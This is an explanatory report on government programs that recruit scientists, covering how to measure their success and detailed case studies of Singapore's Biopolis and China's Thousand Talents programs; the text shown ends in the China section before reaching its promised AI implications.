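# What state programs to recruit scientists achieved in biotechnology, and what that implies for AI

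## What is a state scientist-recruitment program, and how can one tell whether it worked?

A state scientist-recruitment program is a government scheme that pays or equips scientists to move to a country, or to work there for part of each year. Singapore used such schemes to staff Biopolis, its biomedical research campus. China launched the best-known one, Thousand Talents, in 2008 and aimed it mostly at Chinese scientists working abroad. Chinese local governments had started at least 183 such programs by 2019, according to the US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024).

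These programs overlap with immigration policy but go further by seeking out particular people and offering them a salary, a laboratory or a research grant. Immigration policies such as the European Union's Blue Card and points systems like Canada's only make it easier to immigrate. The Blue Card lets a skilled foreigner live and work in the EU once an employer there has offered a job, and a points system admits people whose age, education and experience add up to a high enough score.

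American official definitions are harder to use because they were written with security in mind. The US Department of Energy (2019) describes the programs as "any foreign-state-sponsored attempt to acquire U.S. scientific-funded research" through recruitment, which makes the accusation part of the definition. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy uses a much broader definition. Its *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2024) cover any position or activity for which a foreign country, or an entity based in one, gives a person money, research funding, free travel or even an honorific title, whether or not the government sponsors it. There are exceptions for things like conferences and sabbaticals, but an ordinary professorship in Toronto would seem to fit. A footnote quotes a plainer definition from Congress's auditors, which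 is close to the ordinary meaning and covers any effort that a foreign government organizes, manages or funds to recruit science and technology professionals or students.

### Four designs

The most visible kind of program hires star scientists from abroad, meaning researchers whose output or citations place them near the top of their field. The host offers each one a laboratory, staff and long-term money, often regardless of nationality. China's 111 Program, which began in 2005, aimed to bring in 1,000 foreign scholars from the world's top 100 universities and research centers. Hosts hope that a famous name will attract students, younger colleagues and perhaps companies. But a star usually already has a permanent post and a full laboratory, so recruiting one is expensive, and other universities will keep making offers after the move.

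Other programs try to bring back early-career expatriates. A returnee is someone who trained or worked abroad and then moved back to their country of origin. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talent Program in 1994 for scientists under 45, and the youth branch of Thousand Talents was for academics under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral research. Such a program can offer scientists independence, with their own laboratory years before they might get one abroad. These recruits cost less than stars and have most of their careers ahead of them, but the selection panel has to guess who will do well.

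A part-time appointment is a post in the host country that a scientist holds alongside a main job elsewhere. It is much cheaper than a full-time one. Under China's Changjiang Scholar Program, a full-time recruit usually got more than 2 million yuan (about $279,000) to start a laboratory, while a part-time recruit got roughly 300,000 yuan plus 30,000 for each month spent in China. The scientist also gives up nothing at home. The National Academies note that a student who finishes a degree in the United States and goes home carries knowledge across the border once, whereas a professor who shuttles back and forth can do so every year, perhaps to a Chinese laboratory that mirrors the American one. Host countries therefore find part-time appointments attractive, and the scientists' main employers find them alarming.

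Finally, a government can pay for a student's education abroad on condition that the student comes back, which means choosing people before they have done any research. The *National Science Scholarship (BS-PhD)* from A*STAR, Singapore's science agency, funds up to eight years of study at a leading overseas institution. In return, the scholar owes six years of work, including a one-year research attachment before the doctorate. The country where the student trains can also impose an obligation. Foreign Fulbright fellows, for example, must leave the United States after their doctorates. *Do return requirements increase international knowledge diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie 2016) studies the effects of that rule. In an earlier talk on the same work, Kahn and MacGarvie described fellowship money conditional on return as the most common policy for getting students home.

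### Why governments pay

The usual reason for a government to recruit scientists rather than rely on their published papers is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. A protocol for growing a difficult cell line will list the temperature and the ingredients, but it probably won't explain what healthy cells look like on the third day or which steps beginners tend to get wrong. A laboratory without this knowledge can spend a year failing to repeat a published result.

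A second reason is spillovers, which are gains in the work of people who were not recruited. The postdoc who learns the cell technique may take it to the laboratory next door, or to a company. Spillovers are also the economic case for using public money instead of leaving recruitment to employers. A university has little reason to pay for benefits that go to the rest of the country, so without a subsidy it will recruit fewer scientists than would be best for the country.

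Countries also resent paying to educate people who then make their careers abroad. The National Academies date China's deliberate attempt at a "reverse brain drain" to the Hundred Talent Program. Argentina set up a repatriation fund, RAICES, for a similar purpose.

### A chain of outcomes

A recruitment program can be judged by who accepts, how long they stay, what they produce, what others learn from them, and whether industry gains. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the next. A program can recruit excellent scientists who leave when the money runs out, or keep them for decades in an institute that works with nobody else in the country. It can also raise the standard of university biology across a city without ever leading to a drug company. Much of the disagreement about these programs comes from people judging them by different measures.

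Staying needs particular care, since three different numbers go by similar names.

- **Program retention** is the share of a program's recruits who are still in the host country some years later. The time to measure it is after the first contract ends. A head count in the fifth year of a six-year scholarship bond mostly measures the bond.
- **Home retention** starts from everyone with an undergraduate degree from a country, and is the share who now work there, including those who left and came back. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by an international affairs think tank, uses this measure for AI researchers. The undergraduate degree is only a rough stand-in for origin: a Chinese citizen who went to college in Canada counts as Canadian.
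- **The stay rate** belongs to the country that granted the doctorate, and is the share of its foreign doctoral graduates who remain. The American figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which looks at graduates on temporary visas about five years after the degree and again at about ten. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) puts the five-year rate at 73 percent for people who graduated in 2017–19, and at 83 percent for those from China.

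These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people finish a physics degree in some country. Nine hundred stay, and 100 go to the United States for a doctorate. Five years after finishing the doctorate, 83 of them are still there and 17 have come home. The American stay rate is 83 percent, but home retention is 917 out of 1,000, or about 92 percent. The government then recruits ten of the 83, and six remain after their contracts end. Program retention is 60 percent, while home retention has risen by 0.6 percentage points.

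It also matters whether a figure compares snapshots or tracks the same people. The 2026 Carnegie numbers compare everyone who had a paper at a leading AI conference in 2025 with everyone who had one in 2022. Home retention measured this way can rise without anyone moving back, if more new graduates stay in their home country. To find out whether Chinese researchers in the United States were leaving, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to update its records on a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference.

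Most studies measure a recruit's output by counting papers and citations, but the order of authors also matters. In laboratory sciences, the last author usually heads the group that produced the paper. A recruit who moves from first author to last has probably gone from working in someone else's group to leading one, even if the number of papers they publish hasn't changed.

It is harder to tell whether other scientists learned from a returnee. Local scientists who write papers with a returnee may improve because of the returnee, or because foreign contacts of any kind help. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), describes one way to separate the two. Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and colleagues took scientists who already had coauthors outside China and followed them before and after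 their first paper with a returnee. These scientists already had whatever benefit foreign contacts bring, so a change at that point more plausibly comes from the returnee. Wang (2014), who gathered data on 4,183 people from 81 countries who had worked in the United States on exchange visas, argues that returnees succeed in passing on knowledge only if they have deep enough ties to both the workplace they left and the one they joined.

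Whether recruited scientists help industry also depends on things a recruiter doesn't control. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that skilled people give a country an advantage only inside institutions that can turn their skills into knowledge, products and scale. For a biologist, those institutions would include investors, hospitals willing to run trials and a regulator able to judge them.

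Biotechnology is the best-documented field in which to follow the whole chain. Singapore and China both recruited heavily in the life sciences from the 2000s on, so there are long careers to study. Each link also leaves records, from papers whose laboratory head can be identified to patents, clinical trials and company filings.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Selection panels look for scientists whose careers are rising, and such scientists tend to keep rising wherever they work. Comparing the number of papers a recruit published before and after the move is therefore a bad test of whether a program worked.

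In another invented example, a program's recruits published 2 papers a year before they moved and 3 a year afterwards, so the ministry announces a gain of 1 paper a year. A researcher compares the recruits with scientists of the same age and field, with the same earlier record, who stayed abroad. Those scientists went from 2 papers a year to 2.5 over the same period, so half a paper of the recruits' improvement would probably have come anyway. The estimated gain is therefore 1 minus 0.5, or 0.5 papers a year. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

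This pattern appears in real data. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, studied 11,535 professors who changed universities within the United States between 2011 and 2020. In one analysis, which compared them with colleagues who had not moved or had not yet moved, they published roughly 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move than in the baseline period. But their output had already been rising before they left. When Yan and Ni compared each mover with a similar professor from the same department, rank and doctoral cohort, the difference in both papers and citations was close to zero. The movers' share of new coauthors did rise, by about two percentage points.

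That is a warning about method, not a verdict on recruitment programs. An American professor who moves between research universities doesn't get a state-funded laboratory, and may already have had a decent one. Moving between countries may do more. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) compares researchers who moved abroad with others who had similar citation rates at that point in their careers, and the movers pull ahead immediately. This is some evidence of a real gain, but it is weaker than it looks. Researchers with similar citation rates at the time of the move may be on different paths, so a scientist whose rate is rising can be matched with one whose rate has leveled off.

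In *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) account for the direction each scientist's career was already taking. For each of 1,563 recruits to the Young Thousand Talents, the early-career Chinese program, they first looked for scientists in the same discipline who had started at about the same time and had similar totals of papers and citations. They then weighted those scientists so that their combined record followed the recruit's year by year up to the move.

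The study compared award winners with two groups of similar scientists, one that had never moved across a border and one that had moved to China without winning the award. Having both groups matters more than the technique, because it separates the effect of the award from the effect of moving. In the invented example, suppose the scientists who moved without an award rose from 2 papers to 2.8. Moving would then account for 0.3 of the gain and the award for only 0.2. A government deciding whether to keep paying for awards needs to know the effect of the award alone.

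The host country's gain also depends on whether the recruit would have come without the award. If she would otherwise have stayed abroad, the host gains all 3 of her papers a year, and the world gains 0.5. If she was coming home anyway, the host would have had 2.8 papers a year without the award, so it gains only 0.2. A program can therefore barely raise its recruits' productivity and still be well worth its cost to the host country, if it attracts people who would not otherwise have come.

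Scientists who decline an award are therefore a useful comparison group. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* summarizes a study by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, who compared 399 scientists who accepted the award with 73 who turned it down. The same panels had chosen both groups, so the panels' ability to spot promising scientists doesn't explain differences between them. But the scientists' own choice may still bias the comparison against the program. Those with secure posts and large grants have more to give up, so the scientists who declined may well be stronger than those who accepted. This means recruits can look outstanding compared with their whole field but weaker than those who declined.

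Shi and his coauthors compared recruits' output after the move with that of matched scientists who had remained in academia abroad, then repeated the comparison with funding and team size held constant. The second comparison shows whether recruits did better for reasons other than funding and team size. But money is most of what the program provides, so the first comparison is more useful to a finance ministry that wants to know what it bought.

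Matching scientists on their publications has limits that more data on papers won't remove. Huang and colleagues could match only 555 of their 1,563 recruits to a mover without an award who had a similar enough publication record. They took this as a sign that the award winners were unusually strong, and it means the comparison leaves out many of the people the program most wanted. The databases also miss much of what makes someone move. Of two biologists with identical records, one may have just heard that tenure is unlikely, or may have a sick parent in Shanghai. A matched comparison understates the program's effect on those who accept if their prospects abroad were getting worse, and overstates it if they were the ones most eager to run a laboratory.

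## What did Singapore get from Biopolis?

Over two decades, Singapore gained a respected set of public research institutes and a large drug-manufacturing industry. The foreign scientists it recruited built the institutes, but they probably had little to do with most of the factories. Nobody can prove this, because no similar country did everything else Singapore did without recruiting scientists. The best available evidence is the order of events, the careers of the recruits and the kinds of business that grew.

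### Stealing whales

In 1984 the biologist Sydney Brenner warned Lee Kuan Yew, then prime minister, that without research Singapore would "remain a nation of technicians". Philip Yeo, the official who did most to act on the warning, recounted it in a 2025 lecture at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. He approved a two-year, $40 million loan that paid for the country's first biomedical research institute, the Institute of Molecular and Cell Biology.

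A much larger push began in 2000. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 had made officials nervous about relying on electronics, and they chose biomedical science as another industry to build. The fullest account of what followed is the Policy Links Unit's *Singapore’s Biomedical Cluster* (2021), a study from a consultancy owned by the University of Cambridge. Singapore had drug factories but very little biomedical research, so Yeo, who chaired A*STAR until 2007, set out to recruit senior scientists from abroad, expecting them to attract good students and junior researchers. He and Brenner drew up a list of 100 names, and Yeo traveled the world to court them, which he called "stealing whales".

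Singapore recruited several senior scientists. Edison Liu left a senior post at the US National Cancer Institute in 2001 to start the Genome Institute of Singapore. Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, arrived in 2002 with a grant of S$6 million (a Singapore dollar, or S$, was worth about 76 US cents in 2010). Yoshiaki Ito, a cancer researcher, reached the compulsory retirement age of 63 at his Japanese university and moved to Singapore with his entire laboratory staff. Others took part-time appointments. Brenner divided his time between Singapore and San Diego, and California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers* reported that Edward Holmes and Judith Swain, two senior figures at the University of California's San Diego medical school, would keep part-time jobs at the school.

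Biopolis opened in late 2003, near the National University of Singapore and its hospital. Public institutes took most of the space in the first five years, and the government marketed later buildings to companies. About 1,500 scientists worked there by 2005.

Officials didn't want to depend on foreigners forever. Neal Copeland, an American mouse geneticist who ran the Institute of Molecular and Cell Biology, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center around 2008 that 80 to 90 percent of the leaders of A*STAR's institutes were foreign-born. To produce Singaporean successors, the government was paying for about 1,000 students to earn doctorates abroad by 2015. In return, each student owed five years of postdoctoral work at Biopolis, and the government hoped at least half would stay longer.

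### Money without tenure

A*STAR freed its scientists from applying for grants. Each institute received a block of money, and its scientists worked out with their directors how to divide it. According to the medical magazine Proto (2010), the public laboratories at Biopolis got $200 million this way in 2007 and employed 453 research scientists and engineers with doctorates. That is about $440,000 per person, nearly twice the upper limit of the main grant that the US National Institutes of Health gives to laboratory heads. Chia Lin Wei, a biologist at the Genome Institute, spent three years developing a more efficient way to sequence DNA, which she said would have been difficult with traditional funding.

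In exchange, the scientists gave up job security. Contracts ran for three to five years, even for institute directors. Each scientist agreed to publish a set number of papers and file a set number of patent applications by a deadline. Managers reviewed progress twice a year, and A*STAR asked people who fell short to leave.

A*STAR held institutions to targets too. In 2004 it agreed to pay for a branch of the Johns Hopkins medical school at Biopolis, and in 2006 it decided not to renew the deal because Hopkins had missed eight of its 13 targets. The main target was to persuade 12 senior investigators with international reputations to work in Singapore, and only one Hopkins faculty member qualified. Hopkins also fell short of the eight patents and eight clinical studies that A*STAR expected.

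Ian McNiece, who led the Hopkins team, accepted that it had missed several targets, but he thought A*STAR had given up far too early. He also argued that people with a patent quota will try to patent everything. The university's vice dean for research said Hopkins had wanted to develop younger researchers, not hire famous ones. Still, Hopkins had a famous name, a well-equipped building and government money, and it recruited only one star scientist in two years, while Yeo recruited his by finding out what each scientist wanted.

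### Who stayed

Seven of the best-known recruits had quite different careers in Singapore.

| Recruit | Previous base | Full time in Singapore | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison Liu | US National Cancer Institute | 2001–2011 | Jackson Laboratory, Maine; kept a Singapore laboratory for another year |
| Alan Colman | A biotech company in Scotland | 2002–2008 | King's College London; kept Singapore posts until 2013 |
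| Yoshiaki Ito | A Japanese university | From 2002 | Moved to a cancer institute at the National University of Singapore in 2008 |
| David and Birgitte Lane | University of Dundee | 2005–2007 and again from 2009 | He was still A*STAR's chief scientist in 2020 |
| Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins | US National Cancer Institute | 2006–2011 | A hospital research institute in Houston |

At the end of 2007, Singapore's star scientists seemed to be leaving. Loo reported Colman's move to London for Reuters in *Singapore biotech drive loses star Dolly-creator scientist*, three months after news that the Lanes were leaving too. Loo said the departures added weight to the World Bank's criticism that Singapore's biotech drive relied too heavily on "footloose" scientists who could leave at short notice. Gawrylewski, in *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist*, counted Colman as the third top stem cell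 scientist to leave in six months.

That alarm was premature. The Lanes had been on sabbatical from Dundee and went back when it ended. Two years later, according to Technology Networks' *Professors Sir David and Birgit Lane to Resume Full-Time Appointments in Singapore*, they left Dundee for full-time posts at A*STAR, he as chief scientist and she as head of its Institute of Medical Biology. Colman did leave, but he remained director of the Singapore Stem Cell Consortium and planned to spend about a quarter of his time there.

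Lee Wei Ling, who headed Singapore's National Neuroscience Institute and was Lee Kuan Yew's daughter, questioned the value of having Colman for a quarter of his time. She told Loo that someone who could run research on so little time was either extremely efficient or too little involved to be worth the money, and that the country had spent billions without significant results. A*STAR's chairman, Lim Chuan Poh, replied that the agency was looking for arrangements that kept top scientists engaged in a meaningful way. Lee's objection is strong if the aim is to pass on tacit knowledge, which takes daily contact, but weaker if the aim is a link to another laboratory, such as the Lanes' connection with Dundee, which led to jointly supervised research students.

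The World Bank's criticism fits Copeland and Jenkins better. The couple had considered Stanford, but lawsuits were holding up the California state money that would have paid for their work there. California Healthline's *Scientists Concerned About Delays of Proposition 71 Funds Choose Singapore Lab* quotes them as saying they would have gone to Stanford if the money had been "in hand". Five years later they left for Houston as the first senior scientists recruited through Texas's new cancer fund, which could borrow up to $3 billion. Their new employer's announcement on Newswise gives no reason for the move. But they had chosen Singapore because California's money was late, so they were always likely to consider an offer from another government.

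Liu left for more personal reasons. *Ed Liu on Singapore Science and Jackson Lab Priorities* (Davies, 2011) reports that Liu had never planned to stay more than 10 to 12 years, because he thought an institution becomes less open to new ideas when its leader knows it too well. He was already planning a handover when the Jackson Laboratory approached him.

Leaving aside the gap in the Lanes' stay, five of these seven people were still working full time in Singapore after a first contract of three to five years would have ended. That is respectable for scientists with plenty of other offers. But these seven were famous enough for reporters to follow, so their record is weak evidence about the hundreds of less prominent recruits. There seems to be no published retention rate for Biopolis as a whole. According to Policy Links, researchers generally blamed the loss of senior scientists on how long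 funding lasted, inconsistent government expectations and changes in funding rules from one five-year plan to the next.

### The successors

Liu's departure was less of a loss because he left Singapore with a working institute where there had been none. According to A*STAR's announcement of his departure, the Genome Institute had grown from three staff to 270, in 27 laboratory groups. It had published about 650 papers, nearly 300 of them in journals with an impact factor above 5, meaning that their recent articles were cited more than five times a year on average. The announcement was a farewell tribute, and it does not compare this output with what the same scientists would have published elsewhere.

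Liu's successor was Ng Huck Hui, a Singaporean he had mentored and the first home-grown scientist to lead one of A*STAR's biomedical institutes. Ng was a returnee who had earned his doctorate in Edinburgh and worked at Harvard before joining the institute in 2003. His career is the best example of what Yeo had planned. A good Singaporean biologist might have come home even without Liu, but he would have found far fewer places to work.

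The scholarships attracted as many scholars as the government wanted. A*STAR's *Biopolis ten years on* says the agency had accepted more than 1,200 doctoral scholars by 2013. Hor, an A*STAR deputy chief executive, later wrote in *How STEM Scholarships Seed Talent for Singapore* that over 1,200 scholars had graduated in two decades. Many went into research at A*STAR or the universities, and others joined companies, started businesses or became government planners.

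Hor gives no percentages, so it is unclear whether half or more of the scholars stayed at Biopolis, as the government had hoped. A useful figure would leave out scholars still under bond. It would also separate those in research from those who had moved to a ministry or a food company, because a scholar who becomes a planner may serve the country well but does not replace a foreign laboratory head.

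Foreign scientists remained essential. Laborjournal's *Majulah Singapura* reported in 2013 that about half of A*STAR's scientists came from abroad. The Institute of Molecular and Cell Biology now has a Singaporean leader, which Yeo mentioned with satisfaction in his 2025 lecture, but it took about 40 years to get one.

### The end of guaranteed budgets

The main change in terms came in 2010. During the preceding recession the government had drawn on its financial reserves for the first time, and officials had argued over whether they could justify so much spending on pure life science. Liu told Davies that some of them were afraid of paying for papers in leading journals that did nothing for the economy. He attributed this fear to Singapore's lack of natural resources and a constant worry that foreign companies would leave.

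In *Mr Lim Hng Kiang at the President’s Science and Technology Awards Dinner*, a speech he gave as trade minister, Lim (2010) announced S$16.1 billion for research over the next five years, up from S$13.6 billion. Seventy percent would go toward economic outcomes, up from 65 percent. A new S$1.35 billion Industry Alignment Fund would pay for projects that public scientists carried out with companies. Scientists would also have to compete for more of their funding.

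The biggest change for A*STAR's biomedical institutes was having to compete for funding. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *Singapore*, a digest of a Bloomberg report, A*STAR had guaranteed their whole budgets, but from April 2011 they would have to compete for 30 percent of government funds. Total spending on biology and medicine still rose by 12 percent, to S$3.7 billion. An institute that competed well might end up with more money than before.

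But the guarantee was a large part of why people had come to Singapore. Copeland had complained that at the National Cancer Institute, a budget could arrive six months into the financial year with cuts in it. Now almost a third of his Singapore institute's money was uncertain. Policy Links describes two years of doubt about budgets, more turnover among researchers, and more time spent applying for grants and looking for industrial partners. Copeland, Jenkins and Liu all left in the year the new rules took effect. The rules may not explain all three departures, because Liu said that the two announcements came together by accident and that the government and the scientists had by then settled many of their differences.

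The government had a reasonable case. A*STAR had always been open about funding research to help the economy, and its patent targets reflected that aim. Companies were also contributing little. From 2000 to 2018, Singapore's private sector spent only 52 cents on biomedical research for every dollar of public money, though it usually outspent the government on research overall. Public scientists were unlikely to raise private spending on biomedical research if they never talked to companies.

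The timing of the 2010 change is harder to defend. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, an A*STAR executive says in *Forget chasing the next Pfizer* (Oh, Tan and See, 2025), and in 2010 most of the Biopolis institutes were less than ten years old. Recruits who moved their families across the world for steady funding will remember that the government changed what it wanted from them. Three years after the change, Schreck (2013), in *Majulah Singapura*, told young European scientists that the first rush of foreigners was over and that anyone unwilling to do business-oriented research would be out of place. A*STAR's scientists lost 20 percent of their guaranteed core funding in 2018, and after further cuts in 2019 some considered moving abroad.

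### Where the factories came from

Most claims that Biopolis succeeded rest on manufacturing. Policy Links puts the value added of biomedical manufacturing, which covers drugs and medical devices, at S$19.6 billion in 2019. (Value added is what a factory earns from its products minus what it pays for materials and services.) That was 20 percent of Singapore's manufacturing value added and about 4 percent of its economy. It had grown 9 percent a year since 2000, compared with 5 percent for manufacturing in general. The number of plants making biologics, which are drugs produced in living cells, rose from zero in 2000 to about 18 in 2019.

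Much of this growth came too early for the recruited scientists to have caused it. Foreign drug companies already had chemical plants in Singapore in the 1990s. The government opened the Tuas Biomedical Park in 1997, four years before Liu arrived, with 370 hectares of land and the roads, power and water already in place. In 2001, companies including Novartis, Eli Lilly and GlaxoSmithKline committed S$845 million to 19 projects. Total output reached S$15 billion in 2004, about a year after Biopolis opened. That exceeded the government's target for 2005 and was more than two-fifths of the 2019 output of S$36 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

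A company that brought in a new high-technology plant could pay no corporate tax for five to ten years, when the normal rate was 25.5 percent. A company making a taxable profit of S$100 million a year from such a plant would have saved S$25.5 million a year, or up to S$255 million over ten years. For comparison, GlaxoSmithKline's large vaccine plant at Tuas cost S$600 million to build.

The industry's figures also suggest that tax mattered. Pharmaceutical manufacturing produced about S$1.5 million of value added per job in 2019, compared with about S$200,000 in manufacturing as a whole. Drug plants are expensive and highly automated, which explains some of that gap. But much of a patented drug's value comes from research the company did years earlier in another country, and the company has some freedom to choose where to record the profit. One would expect high value added per worker if tax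 influenced that choice, so the figure doesn't show that Singapore's scientists made the drugs valuable.

Medical devices are the clearest sign that something other than Biopolis helped drive the industry's growth. They provided 65 percent of the industry's jobs in 2019, and their value added had grown by 12 percent a year since 2000, faster than that of drugs. Yet the government added medical technology to its biomedical strategy only in 2013, and the star cancer biologists at Biopolis can hardly explain the growth of factories making pacemakers and contact lenses.

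The strongest case that public research helped industry is in biologics. A-Bio, a state-funded company started in 2003, took over a small production facility from a public bioprocessing center. It made trial batches of a vaccine for GlaxoSmithKline, which then decided to build its S$600 million plant. The government's investment arm also put money into a US$250 million biologics plant with Lonza, a Swiss manufacturer, and Genentech later bought the plant. Public laboratories and training clearly helped here. But research on manufacturing methods had started in 1995, before Biopolis opened. The useful skills were also those of process engineers, while the star scientists Singapore recruited were mostly geneticists and cancer biologists.

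Star scientists may have had more influence on the research laboratories that companies opened at Biopolis. Novartis opened an institute for tropical diseases there in 2004, and the Japanese drug company Chugai started an antibody laboratory in 2012. Such laboratories need trained biologists nearby. Recruiting famous scientists may also have convinced companies that Singapore was serious, although that effect is hard to see in data. Low taxes can't be the whole explanation, since other countries offered them too. Singapore also had a stable government, widespread English and land ready to build on.

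Yeo seems to have seen recruiting companies and recruiting scientists as separate jobs. "To capture a corporate, I offer tax incentives," he said in his 2025 lecture, whereas a scientist required a personal approach. Tax incentives, land and state investment probably account for most of the factory growth, though the evidence doesn't support an exact percentage. Singapore could probably have had most of that growth without the star scientists.

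### Research, drugs and start-ups

The case for Biopolis itself has to rest on research and its results. Singapore had 7,150 biomedical researchers in 2018, or 128 for every 100,000 residents, about five times the American rate. The comparison favors Singapore a little because it sets a city against a whole country, and greater Boston would be a harder test.

Biopolis certainly grew, but probably not as fast as a chart in the Policy Links study suggests. The chart shows 1,500 researchers on the campus in 2005, 4,300 in 2010 and 5,600 in 2016. But the study's text describes the 4,300 as international researchers in all of Singapore and the 5,600 as employees. It also says that Singapore had about 5,400 researchers in 2011, almost half of them at Biopolis, which would be fewer than 2,700. Proto reported 2,300 at the start of 2010.

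Only 17 percent of biomedical research jobs were in the private sector, compared with 54 percent of research jobs across the economy. The government had put about S$14 billion into biomedical research since 2000 and was still the main employer of biomedical researchers. A country that wanted an industry based on its own discoveries would hope to have more scientists working in companies after 18 years.

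This may be why informed people disagree about the whole project. In 2019 two former civil servants and a government adviser called the biomedical cluster "not-so-successful" and said it had grown slowly compared with the petrochemical complex on Jurong Island. Policy Links replies that official statistics and most other assessments contradict them. The statistics do show fast growth in factories. But if the cluster means the companies that grew out of Biopolis research, the critics had a good case in 2019, because by 2016 only a few drug companies had spun out of the campus and only a couple of new diagnostic tests discovered there had reached the market.

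Singapore's biotech industry has grown since then. Oh and colleagues count more than 70 biotech companies there in 2025, seven times as many as in 2012. One of them, Hummingbird Bioscience, licensed a cancer drug to an American company in 2023 in a deal worth US$430 million. *After 25 Years of Investment, Singapore’s Biomedical Ambition Shows Real Progress* (Wu, 2026) reports that at least seven local biotech companies have raised S$100 million or more since 2020, which only one had done before. Some companies have failed, including Tessa Therapeutics, which was developing immune-cell treatments for cancer and went into liquidation in 2023, a year after raising US$126 million.

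Singapore has also produced approved drugs. Vonjo, a treatment for bone marrow cancer that US regulators approved in 2022, came from S*BIO, a joint venture that the government set up with the American company Chiron in 2000. Chugai's Singapore laboratory developed crovalimab, a US-approved antibody for a rare blood disorder. Both drugs came through partnerships with foreign companies, and neither is a blockbuster. Singapore still has no internationally known drug company of its own.

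Manufacturing has meanwhile slowed. Output was almost S$38 billion in 2023, only slightly above the 2019 level. The industry's share of the economy was 2.6 percent, down from about 4 percent if the two figures are comparable. Employment rose to 26,481. Graduates haven't found it easy to enter the sector, and Wu cites one from the National University of Singapore who saw job advertisements draw more than 100 applicants within hours.

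The government's current research plan, RIE2030, provides €25 billion over five years, according to Meetings International, and health is still a priority, with more emphasis on healthy aging. But start-ups now have the most trouble hiring managers who have taken a drug through trials and sold it, and Yeo's recruiting drive was not designed to find them. An executive at one Singapore company told Oh and colleagues that the country will have to keep bringing such managers in from abroad.

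## Whom did China's Thousand Talents programs attract, and what did they produce?

China ran national competitions that selected thousands of people, nearly all of Chinese origin, whereas Singapore recruited its senior scientists one at a time and most were foreigners. Most of the established professors China selected kept their jobs abroad and worked in China for part of the year. The younger scientists moved to China and published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because China gave them their own laboratories.

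### A program run by the Communist Party

By 2008 Chinese ministries had been trying to bring scientists home for more than a decade, and the Communist Party's leaders thought the results were poor. A group that the Party set up in 2003 to coordinate the ministries had changed little. So Li Yuanchao, head of the Party's Organization Department, which controls senior appointments across the state, launched Thousand Talents himself. According to *The Best are yet to Come* (Zweig, Kang and Wang, 2020), Li also wanted to change how Chinese universities and institutes were run.

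The program's founding rules, *海外高层次人才引进暂行办法*, set a target of about 2,000 recruits in five to ten years and put the office that ran the program inside the Organization Department. A working group of officials from at least 18 government and Party bodies, including the central bank and the police ministry, oversaw that office. Such a broad group made sense because a professor who moves with a family needs a visa, a school place and perhaps a job for a spouse, and no single ministry controls all of those.

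Recruits got a 1 million yuan bonus (about $150,000), medical benefits and a salary meant to reflect what they had earned abroad. The program had accepted 1,510 of 6,200 applicants by August 2011, according to Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2011).

Li at first expected everyone to spend at least six months a year in China, but too few people signed up, so he accepted a part-time option. Its rules, *“千人计划”短期项目实施细则*, required a three-year contract with at least two months a year in China, and the central government paid 500,000 yuan. Officials meant this track to supplement the full-time one, but it quickly became the main one among academics. Zweig and Wang studied 501 early recruits. Three-quarters were academics or researchers, and almost three-quarters of those were part-time.

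The Thousand Talents programs also had tracks for entrepreneurs and for foreign experts without Chinese ancestry, but few foreigners came. Beijing's city government ran a similar program. According to Tajima (2018), *中国における「海外高度人材」の受け入れ政策をめぐる諸問題*, 97 percent of the 511 people it had recruited by 2014 were ethnic Chinese. Of the 511, 146 also held the national award.

In early 2009, Rao Yi, then dean of life sciences at Peking University, criticized a rule that let universities use the program only for people who had been full professors abroad. He warned that judging people by rank instead of ability might bring back some who could not work well in China. He also feared that good young scientists would put off coming home until they were senior enough to qualify.

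The youth branch, created in 2010, dealt with much of that criticism. Its recruits had to move full time. In return, each got 500,000 yuan tax-free and a start-up grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan. Under the branch's rules, *青年海外高层次人才引进工作细则*, a university could apply only after it and the scientist had agreed in principle on the move. Earlier recruits helped choose later ones. CSET's *Situation Report on CAS Work on the Youth Thousand Talents Program* describes one round in which 7 to 11 experts read each application, at least two of them Thousand Talents recruits, and all 46 members of the final panel came from the program.

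The government planned to select about 400 young scientists a year and 2,000 by 2015, according to NISTEP (2014), a Japanese government institute that studies science policy. The government came close to this goal. Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping Science?*, collected the yearly figures and checked winners' websites and CVs to see who had taken up the award.

| Year | Applicants | Selected | Took up the award |
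|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,035 | 152 | 134 |
| 2012 | 1,609 | 399 | 315 |
| 2013 | 2,376 | 581 | 498 |
| 2015 | 2,241 | 664 | 558 |
| 2016 | 2,325 | 565 | 496 |
| 2017 | 6,604 | 1,228 | 1,083 |

These 3,589 winners were on average 34.6 years old and five and a half years past their doctorates. About 60 percent had done postdoctoral work in the United States. Nearly 40 percent had earned their doctorates in China, so the branch also brought back people who had left only after finishing their degrees. Together with the older recruits, they brought the program to more than 7,600 people, over 1,400 of them in the life sciences.

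### Why the senior scientists kept their jobs abroad

*Can China Bring Back the Best?* (Zweig and Wang, 2013) concluded that Thousand Talents had brought entrepreneurs back full time, but not the very best scientists and academics.

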